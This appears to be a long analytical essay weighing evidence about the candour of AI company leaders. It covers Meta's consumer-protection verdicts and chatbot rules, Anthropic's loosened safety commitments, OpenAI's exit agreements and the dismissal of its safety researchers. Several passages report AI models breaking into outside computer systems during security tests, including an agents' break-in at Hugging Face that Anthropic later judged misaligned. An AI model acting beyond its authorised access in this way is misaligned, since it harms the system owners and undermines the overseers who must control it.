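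The New Mexico child safety case bears more directly on honesty. Jurors watched a recording of Zuckerberg's deposition, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026). PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* reported that they also had to consider whether specific safety statements by Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Antigone Davis, Meta's head of global safety, had misled users. They found against Meta. The penalty was based on 37,500 violations on each of two counts, at the maximum of $5,000 per violation, according to MLex. Those totals don't show whose statements the jurors disbelieved.

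A New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken consumer law, partly through false statements. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said that Meta's executives "lied to the public about what they knew", in a statement quoted in JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026). His claim goes further than the verdict, because an executive can make a false statement in public without knowing what the company's safety researchers know.

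In the privacy case, jurors assessed statements by Zuckerberg, Sandberg and others on subjects including data, hate speech and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* counted 26 wilful lies. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) reported that the state won on 31 of the 34 jury questions, with wilful violations in every category. But *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026) reported that the state had failed to prove that Meta made false claims about removing harmful content. The accounts may conflict because Meta won on some statements about moderation and lost on others.

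Hendricks quoted Zuckerberg's 2010 promise that Facebook would never sell users' information and wrote that the jury "didn't buy it", but did not list the jury's answers for each of Zuckerberg's statements. The completed verdict form could show whether the jurors found that promise false.

The 43.9 million violations are a poor measure of how often anyone lied. The jurors accepted that a misleading statement could deceive all of New Mexico's 2.1 million people, so about twenty statements would reach that total. Meta's lawyer objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican saw the statements or was harmed by them. That is a serious argument about the size of the penalty, roughly $570 per violation, but it doesn't address whether the statements were accurate.

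The Oakland settlement deprived the public of some evidence. According to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), Mosseri had denied hiding safety information on the day before the settlement, and Zuckerberg was expected to testify. Meta had many other reasons to settle with 52 attorneys general, so the timing is weak evidence that it specifically feared his testimony.

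### The chatbot rules and Zuckerberg's part in them

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour by the company's chatbots. It allowed the chatbots to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the version of the report on Global News, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

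Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. It told Engadget that its policies prohibited sexualised content about children and that the document's examples and notes were separate from those policies (*An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations*). Meta also called the passage an error. A single line in a long document could be an error, but several departments had approved the document. Senator Markey's office objected in its *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* that Meta had used the rules internally and revised them only when the press found out. The reported list of approvals does not show that Zuckerberg read the document.

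Evidence about Zuckerberg's own decisions came out in January 2026, when New Mexico filed internal Meta emails and messages in its child safety case. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described them in detail. In early 2024, Meta was about to launch AI companions, chatbots that play a character and can act as a friend or romantic partner. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that letting adults create underage romantic characters was not "advisable or defensible", and Davis agreed that safety staff should push to block such characters.

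None of the documents is by Zuckerberg, so each gives his view at second hand or further removed:

- A message from February 2024 reported that he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults using underage characters for romance.
- A summary of a meeting on 20 February said that he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed", emphasised choice and "non-censorship", and wanted to allow adults racier conversations.
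- In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision".

The Reuters headline is too simple, because according to the February message, Zuckerberg supported two of the restrictions his safety staff wanted. Meta's spokesman made the same point and accused the state of cherry-picking. The evidence on parental controls counts against Zuckerberg but is weak, because an employee was repeating what managers said he had decided, and managers sometimes use a chief executive's name to end an argument. The meeting summary is better evidence because someone wrote it to record the discussion. If the summary is accurate, Zuckerberg responded to a proposal for tighter rules by asking for looser ones.

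Zuckerberg's policy chief, Nick Clegg, also thought the approach unwise and asked in an email whether Meta wanted its products to be known for sexual interactions with teenagers. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to the companions until it had built a new version. The state's account of Zuckerberg's chatbot decisions remains an allegation, because the findings reported from the New Mexico trials concern Facebook and Instagram.

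### From social media to AI risk

Critics argue that Meta will treat warnings about more dangerous AI the way it has treated internal warnings about social media. Staff identified a possible harm in the ranking formula, the cosmetic filters and the companions, and each time proposed a restriction that would have reduced use of the product. Zuckerberg chose fewer restrictions than they wanted in all three cases, according to the available accounts. He will also decide whether to release a frontier model when his safety staff object, and nobody at Meta can outvote him.

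Differences between the products make this prediction less certain. Researchers still dispute how much social media harms teenagers, so when Zuckerberg said he had seen no data on the filters, he may have been giving an honest opinion about weak evidence. A test in which a model helps someone make a weapon would be harder to dismiss. But a leader racing competitors has more reason to dismiss such a test. The companions were also already an AI product, so the pattern has continued through one change of technology.

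Clegg and Sandberg have left Meta, and in 2025 the company put its AI work under a new group with leaders from outside. This turnover matters a lot for claims about Meta's lawyers and research managers, whose successors may behave differently, but much less for claims about Zuckerberg's own decisions.

The most serious problem with this evidence is how the documents were selected. Haugen copied documents that worried her, and state lawyers chose their filings to support their case. If safety staff sent Zuckerberg 200 proposals and he accepted 190, critics could still fill a complaint with the other ten. He may equally have rejected most of them. An auditor could draw a random sample of the safety proposals that reached him and count how many he approved and how much those cost Meta. Nobody outside Meta has done this, and his approval rate can't be calculated from the critics' documents.

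Selection also distorts comparisons with other companies. Meta employed many researchers to study its users, and they left written findings that whistleblowers and courts could find. A rival that never asked teenagers about unwanted advances would have had no survey to leak. Executives at other AI companies could respond to Meta's experience by studying fewer risks, or by having lawyers review findings before anyone writes them down. The small public record of xAI ignoring internal research is therefore weak evidence that Musk listens to his safety staff better than Zuckerberg does.

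## Anthropic's promises compared with its later decisions

Meta's critics needed leaks and court orders to get most of their evidence, but anyone can look up a published promise. Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety promises, so its critics have many to compare with its later decisions. This kind of evidence is unfair to companies that commit themselves in writing, because a company that promises little has fewer promises to break.

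### How to compare a promise with a decision

Comparing a promise with a later decision starts with the promise's original wording, because later summaries often make it sound firmer than it was. It also matters who made the promise and how binding it was. A contract binds a company more than a policy its board can amend, and a policy binds it more than a blog post or a remark over dinner. The remaining questions are whether the company announced the change before acting on it, whether it explained why, and whether a careful reader of the original text could have seen the change coming.

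A company that abandons a promise breaks its word, but it deceives no one if it announces the change before people act on the promise. It fails in candour only if it lets them go on relying on the old promise.

The table applies the method to five of Anthropic's positions.

| Earlier position | How binding it was | Later decision | Did Anthropic announce the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023: no wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities | A statement of aims | From March 2024: released models that beat competitors on many tests | No, though Amodei later defended being in the lead |
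| September 2023: pause if safety measures fall behind | A policy the board could amend | February 2026: dropped the unilateral commitment | Yes |
| 2024: no Saudi buyers for its shares | A decision about one sale | July 2025: sought investment from the Gulf | To staff, and the message leaked |
| June 2025: opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws | A newspaper article | Autumn 2026: drafted a bill overriding many state laws | No, and the draft leaked |
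| Before June 2024: no military use | Terms of use the company could change | From June 2024: exceptions, then defence contracts | Yes |

### The frontier of capability

Anthropic wrote in its March 2023 strategy essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had also held back the first version of Claude in 2022.

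A year later Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised that the largest version beat its competitors on most common tests. The investor Dustin Moskovitz and the writer Gwern Branwen then each said that conversations with Amodei had led them to believe Anthropic would not push the frontier with its releases. Their accounts of the impression he gave are independent, but both rely on memories of private conversations.

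The published sentence was about research papers and expressed a wish, so selling a leading model doesn't literally contradict it. Anthropic also argued in the same essay that studying safety required frontier models, so readers could have foreseen that it would build them, though not that it would sell the best ones.

Amodei now argues openly for being in the lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's safe practices help it win staff and customers, which pushes rivals to adopt the same practices. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His messages to early investors and recruits would show whether he once promised them something different. If he did, and never told them he had changed his mind, he was not candid with people who had relied on him.

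### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) according to how dangerous they could be. The company would test its models for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and a model that reached a higher level would need stronger protections. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if those protections weren't ready.

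The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The policy also had an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless development threatened imminent global catastrophe. It had no exception for ordinary competition, which suggests that Anthropic expected to maintain the pause despite such competition.

Anthropic loosened some of the details of its Responsible Scaling Policy before it dropped the commitment to pause. In the first version, it promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. A revision in October 2024 left this promise out, and critics later complained that the company had not drawn attention to the omission. In May 2025, shortly before it first applied the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the kinds of insider theft that those protections had to stop. It still applied them to Claude Opus 4,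 despite some expense and inconvenience.

The third version, in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Time, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

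Anthropic broke its promise openly, announcing the February change and giving its reasons. People who joined the company because of the 2023 pledge still have a fair complaint, since a promise to stop when others won't matters most when competitors are close behind, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors.

### Money from the Gulf

When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in Anthropic in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, according to CNBC. In July 2025, WIRED published a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

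Amodei thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He acknowledged that the investment would probably enrich dictators, and wrote, "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it." He also expected accusations of hypocrisy and warned that investors could gain influence if Anthropic hoped they would invest again. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September.

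He wrote the message at the time, for employees rather than the public, and told them about the drawbacks before the money arrived. This is evidence of his candour with staff. The earlier refusal applied to one sale and was not a promise about later ones. But the message also shows how far his wish to stay at the frontier could shift his position on a question he had treated as one of national security.

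### State laws and military customers

In June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times. He wanted a federal standard requiring companies to be open about their safety practices, and thought it could eventually replace state laws.

In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates argued the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of it. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied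 that policymakers had asked to see its published ideas as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a company circulating a bill is telling Congress what it is asking for.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that by 30 November Amodei was writing that a federal bill should be "primarily" a "floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Readers of his 2025 article could have expected him to accept some federal override. But the draft was hard to reconcile with Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay in which he asked for slower development. Companies often offer legislators a compromise, and the public has no clear right to see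 it. Even so, people who knew only Amodei's essays would have misunderstood what his company was requesting.

Anthropic loosened its rules on military use in stages. In June 2024 it announced exceptions for some government agencies, starting with the analysis of foreign intelligence, and a year later it won a US defence contract worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that it drop two remaining limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Amodei answered that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request", and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had given up its broad restriction when that brought in customers, but it kept the two narrower limits even though it lost a major customer as a result.

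### The critics of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Giving up that money is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. His main charge was a judgement about risk that other well-informed employees dispute.

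Coxon's departure also led to a dispute about honesty. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately.

So8res is Nate Soares, who runs an institute that opposes building superintelligence and is not a neutral judge of Amodei. But Huamani (2026) also reported that Coxon's concerns covered both Anthropic and its competitors. Amodei may have read the post as a complaint about the whole industry, and the word "mainly" makes his description somewhat more defensible. Still, he misdescribed a critic's view in a way that suited him. Tasha McCauley accused Altman of something similar, but Altman was allegedly trying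 to remove a director, which is an important difference.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build AI that improves itself, even as it warns that such AI could escape control. It also says Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who wants companies to build AI as fast as possible.

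The word "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced, but it describes the draft bill well. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center added in its announcement that Anthropic pitches self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. Anyone can check that claim against the company's prospectus. Most of the thousand signatories know only the public record, so their signatures are not firsthand testimony. Some also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin runs another AI company, and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI. But the signatories disagree about almost everything else in AI, so they are unlikely to share one bias against Anthropic.

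A member of Congress has complained more directly about Anthropic's candour. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. Representative Greg Casar (2026) asked Amodei about the incidents, then wrote to him on 2 September that his answer was "insufficient". It had not included the logs Casar requested or fully answered most of his questions, including one about how often models inside the company had acted outside their authorised limits. Vague replies that looked complete would be worse than open refusals, because Casar would not know what was missing.

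Anthropic also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from this claim, and in its own September review it judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The letter could have been an honest early mistake. A dated draft of the review would show what Anthropic's researchers believed when the company sent the letter.

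### Decisions that cost Anthropic something

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine complaints about Anthropic in October, including the letter, the draft bill and the weakened policy. Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he agreed that the company could have handled the letter and the bill better, but defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility.

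One of his examples was Mythos, a class of models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had these models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote, as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*. Mowshowitz accepted that the decisions on the list involved sacrifices, but he thought other considerations had forced the company to make several of them.

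Amodei also kept a promise he made in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the access of employees. On 15 October the company announced that it had given this access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. This is some of the best evidence in his favour, because he let in people who could contradict him. However, the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic's other evaluators have less access.

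In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files a thief would need to copy the model. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

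Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research would continue in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. The 14-day wait, though less conspicuous, would slow AI down more. If Anthropic kept it up as AI increasingly took over its own development, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later.

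The estimate does not show that the training delay was only for appearances, because the delay's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks could help with both. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. The training schedule from before the decision would show whether this was so, and METR's staff may be able to see it.

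### One abandoned commitment each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had never provided that computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

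The promise specified a percentage and a deadline, but OpenAI never published how it would calculate the 20%. It may have planned to provide most of the computing power in later years, but it disbanded the team in less than a year. OpenAI did not announce that it was dropping the pledge, so if Fortune's sources were right, it did worse at announcing and explaining its decision than Anthropic did in February 2026.

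In 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and the promise covered DeepMind. Google dropped the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote in a blog post that global competition for AI leadership had grown and that democracies should lead. They announced new principles but did not mention that the ban on weapons was gone. Because Hassabis signed the post, this is one of the few reversals at Google that the public can connect to him directly.

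Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all banned military uses and then reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reversal is therefore weak evidence about Amodei in particular.

### Three explanations for Anthropic's reversals

Circumstances may really have changed. In 2023 Anthropic could hope that governments would soon impose rules like its own, but by 2026 they mostly hadn't. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Similar retreats at other companies suggest a common cause. But competition alone can't explain why Anthropic dropped a promise it had made while already competing. The case for changed circumstances would be stronger if board papers from February 2026 identified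 new facts, and if Anthropic adopted stricter rules whenever the pressure eased. The November delay fits the second of these, since by then many people considered Anthropic the leader.

Self-serving reasoning is harder to rule out. People can sincerely accept an argument because it lets them do what they already want, and "we must stay at the frontier to make AI safe" can be used to justify almost anything that makes a company larger. The weaker policy, the Gulf money and the early defence contracts all helped Anthropic grow. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down. The refusal to the Pentagon and the wait before releasing Mythos count against this explanation, though Amodei chose the examples on his own list. An evaluator with access to the company's records could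 compare how much evidence its leaders required before loosening a safety rule with how much they required before tightening one.

The public evidence suggests that self-serving reasoning explains the reversals slightly better than changed circumstances alone. The two explanations are hard to separate because a company under real competitive pressure would make many of the same choices.

The third possibility is that Anthropic never meant some promises to bind it. This would be the most serious explanation, because those promises would have been lies. It fits the 2023 policy poorly, since Anthropic spent money on the protections and wrote an emergency exception. It fits the private assurances about the frontier somewhat better, because nobody seems to have written down what would count as breaking them. A 2023 message in which a founder described the pause as a recruiting tool would be strong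 evidence for this explanation, while one in which a founder worried about what Anthropic would lose by pausing would be strong evidence against it. Greg Brockman's journal shows that founders sometimes write such things down, but it became public only because Musk sued. Anthropic's new shareholders could now force a similar disclosure if they sued over its safety claims.

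## Why some accounts become public and others do not

Brockman's journal, Mira Murati's memo to Altman and most of Ilya Sutskever's evidence would probably still be private if Musk had not sued OpenAI. What the public learns about a leader depends on what the leader did and on whether the people who saw it were free to talk and had a reason to.

Suppose Ruth has misled her directors ten times. Her staff have signed contracts promising silence, so each episode has only a 5% chance of coming out. If those chances are independent, there is about a 60% chance that the public never hears about any of them. If each episode had a 50% chance of coming out, that probability would be about one in a thousand. A clean record is therefore good evidence of good conduct only where complaints would easily have become public. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a single lawsuit can make all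 ten episodes public.

The table lists the main obstacles. Legal privilege is the rule that lets clients keep confidential discussions with their lawyers out of court.

| Obstacle | Example | What brought some of the evidence out |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | OpenAI's exit papers before May 2024 | Leaks to the press |
| Dismissal | OpenAI's removal of three safety researchers in 2026, by their account | Their open letter |
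| Private arbitration | Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams | Her book and Senate testimony |
| Legal privilege | WilmerHale's unpublished findings | OpenAI's short summary |
| Settlement | The Oakland case, which ended before Zuckerberg testified | Trials elsewhere |
| Loyalty and shares | Murati's 2022 criticism, which she sent only to Altman | Musk's lawsuit |

How much evidence becomes public also varies by company and subject. Musk had the money and motive to sue OpenAI, and nobody has brought a similar suit against Google DeepMind. State attorneys general used subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents) mainly against Meta. Securities law requires listed companies to disclose what matters to investors, which may not include how a chief executive treats colleagues. Authors and departing employees choose their own subjects. Most of these people are looking for misconduct,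 so a memo showing that a leader promptly gave his board bad news is much less likely to surface than one showing that he hid it.

### The OpenAI exit papers

On 17 May 2024, Vox's Kelsey Piper reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing their vested shares. OpenAI paid its employees partly in shares, and employees normally treat vested shares as earned pay that the company can't take back. According to the article, as quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the promise lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it.

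Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, wrote that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on safety, refused to sign and was prepared to lose his shares.

Altman apologised on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". The first point may well be true, but OpenAI did not need to take anyone's shares if the threat was enough to make people sign.

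Vox published company documents on 22 May that made Altman's last statement harder to believe. The papers that set up OpenAI's shareholding company, which Altman had signed on 10 April 2023, gave that company broad power to cancel former employees' shares or stop them from selling. Jason Kwon, then the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that told departing employees to sign within 60 days to keep their shares. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.

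The documents also showed how OpenAI pressured people to sign. In two cases it gave them seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". After another former employee hired a lawyer, OpenAI said it would exclude him from future share sales, which were almost the only way to turn the shares into money.

Altman's signature proves that he approved the papers, but not that he read every clause. Chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers, so his statement could be an honest account of carelessness. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. His account is hard to reconcile with the emails, because the people sending them clearly knew about the threat. They may have been too junior to discuss it with Altman, however. A lawyer's note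 explaining the clause to him, or an email in which he approved the exit terms, would show that he knew.

Altman and other executives answered staff questions about the contract on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. It did not release those with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Senior employees are more likely to have negotiated such terms, and they also knew Altman best.

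In April 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher then working for its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman of lying. In a declaration supporting a brief by twelve former employees, he called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about what he knew of the agreements, according to Fortune (2025). The judge in Musk's lawsuit refused to accept the brief because its factual claims would not help her decide the legal questions. She did not rule on whether Markov was right, so his charge remains an allegation. A recording of the May 2024 meeting would at least show what Altman told the staff.

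Most of the people OpenAI released made no immediate public comment. Some surely had no complaint. Others may have stayed quiet out of loyalty to friends at the company, or because they still owned its shares.

### Agreements at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, wrote there in mid-2024 that he knew of some. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in July that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and some foreign employment contracts, but had never tied them to vested shares. He said the company had begun removing the terms on 1 June, that people who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone raising safety concerns.

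Anthropic's terms differed from OpenAI's in an important way because they did not threaten vested shares, so someone who refused them gave up only severance pay. The secrecy was similar, though. Anthropic started removing the terms two weeks after the Vox report, probably because of the scandal at OpenAI, and explained this publicly only after Habryka's post. In October 2024 Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such clauses to discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

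Meta went further than either company by enforcing an agreement. In her 2017 severance agreement, Wynn-Williams promised not to disparage Facebook. In March 2025, a day after her memoir came out, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it and stop making critical or damaging remarks about Meta. An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whom the parties agree to use instead of a court. He found that Meta was likely to prove she had broken the contract. He did not decide whether the book was accurate, because a true statement can break a promise not to criticise.

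The order did not bind her publisher, which kept selling the book, and the dispute helped make it a bestseller. Other former employees may still have learned to keep quiet, since few of them could count on a publisher or a Senate hearing to make their accounts public.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. Eleven came from OpenAI, and the four of them who still worked there withheld their names.

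The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many risks of advanced AI come from legal conduct. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that bar criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous route for raising concerns with directors, regulators and an independent organisation, and to tolerate open criticism. They also wanted protection for staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. Companies were likely to resist this last request because it would let each employee judge when the other routes had failed.

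OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A company-run hotline is little help to someone with a complaint about the company's leaders.

The letter described no incident that outsiders could check. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), Casey Newton wrote that technology companies often fund an idealistic safety team, then lose interest and gradually cut its budget, after which some members speak out. If he is right, public critics are disproportionately people who lost an internal argument. They have seen things outsiders haven't, but colleagues who won similar arguments have no reason to write open letters.

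Members of Congress followed up that summer. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked OpenAI whether it protected whistleblowers itself, as it required its suppliers to do. Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, also asked Altman about whistleblower protections, citing a discrepancy between his public comments and reports of OpenAI's conduct.

California passed the most relevant law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Developers of the largest models may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Those employees may also report breaches of the law, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers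 cannot use contracts to remove these rights. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and brief their directors and officers on it every quarter, except any officer accused in a report.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. It would not protect an engineer who told a newspaper that the chief executive had misled the board about an investment.

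US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report AI security flaws or violations of law, and would stop employers from using arbitration agreements to avoid these protections. Congress does not appear to have passed it. In the European Union, whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### The dismissals of October 2026

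OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it had parted ways with three employees, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later the three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reported that they feared the way OpenAI had talked about their dismissals would have a chilling effect on colleagues.

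ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes both the company's and the researchers' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate its agents' July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

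Later that month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) identified the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set their chats with him to delete automatically. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

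Many people in the industry routinely delete messages, though doing so can look like concealment. Sutskever, for example, sent his memo to OpenAI's directors in a disappearing email. The deletions also destroyed evidence that might have cleared the three. Their letter said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, so the dispute may be partly about what counts as sensitive. OpenAI also had reason to worry about spying, because one of its engineers had been arrested before the dismissals on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

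OpenAI ran the investigation and decided its outcome, and no court has reviewed either. To settle whether the dismissals were fair, it would help to have the written policy, any surviving messages and an account from METR of what Korbak told it. The new California law might not protect the researchers even if they are right, because neither METR nor Greenblatt is among the recipients it lists.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, gave a similar account. He said the stated reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers, and that he had earlier upset managers with a memo about weak security. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi stressed that this was only Aschenbrenner's side. Two such disputes are weak evidence that OpenAI retaliates against critics, because a company genuinely enforcing its secrecy rules would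 also fire people who talk to outsiders.

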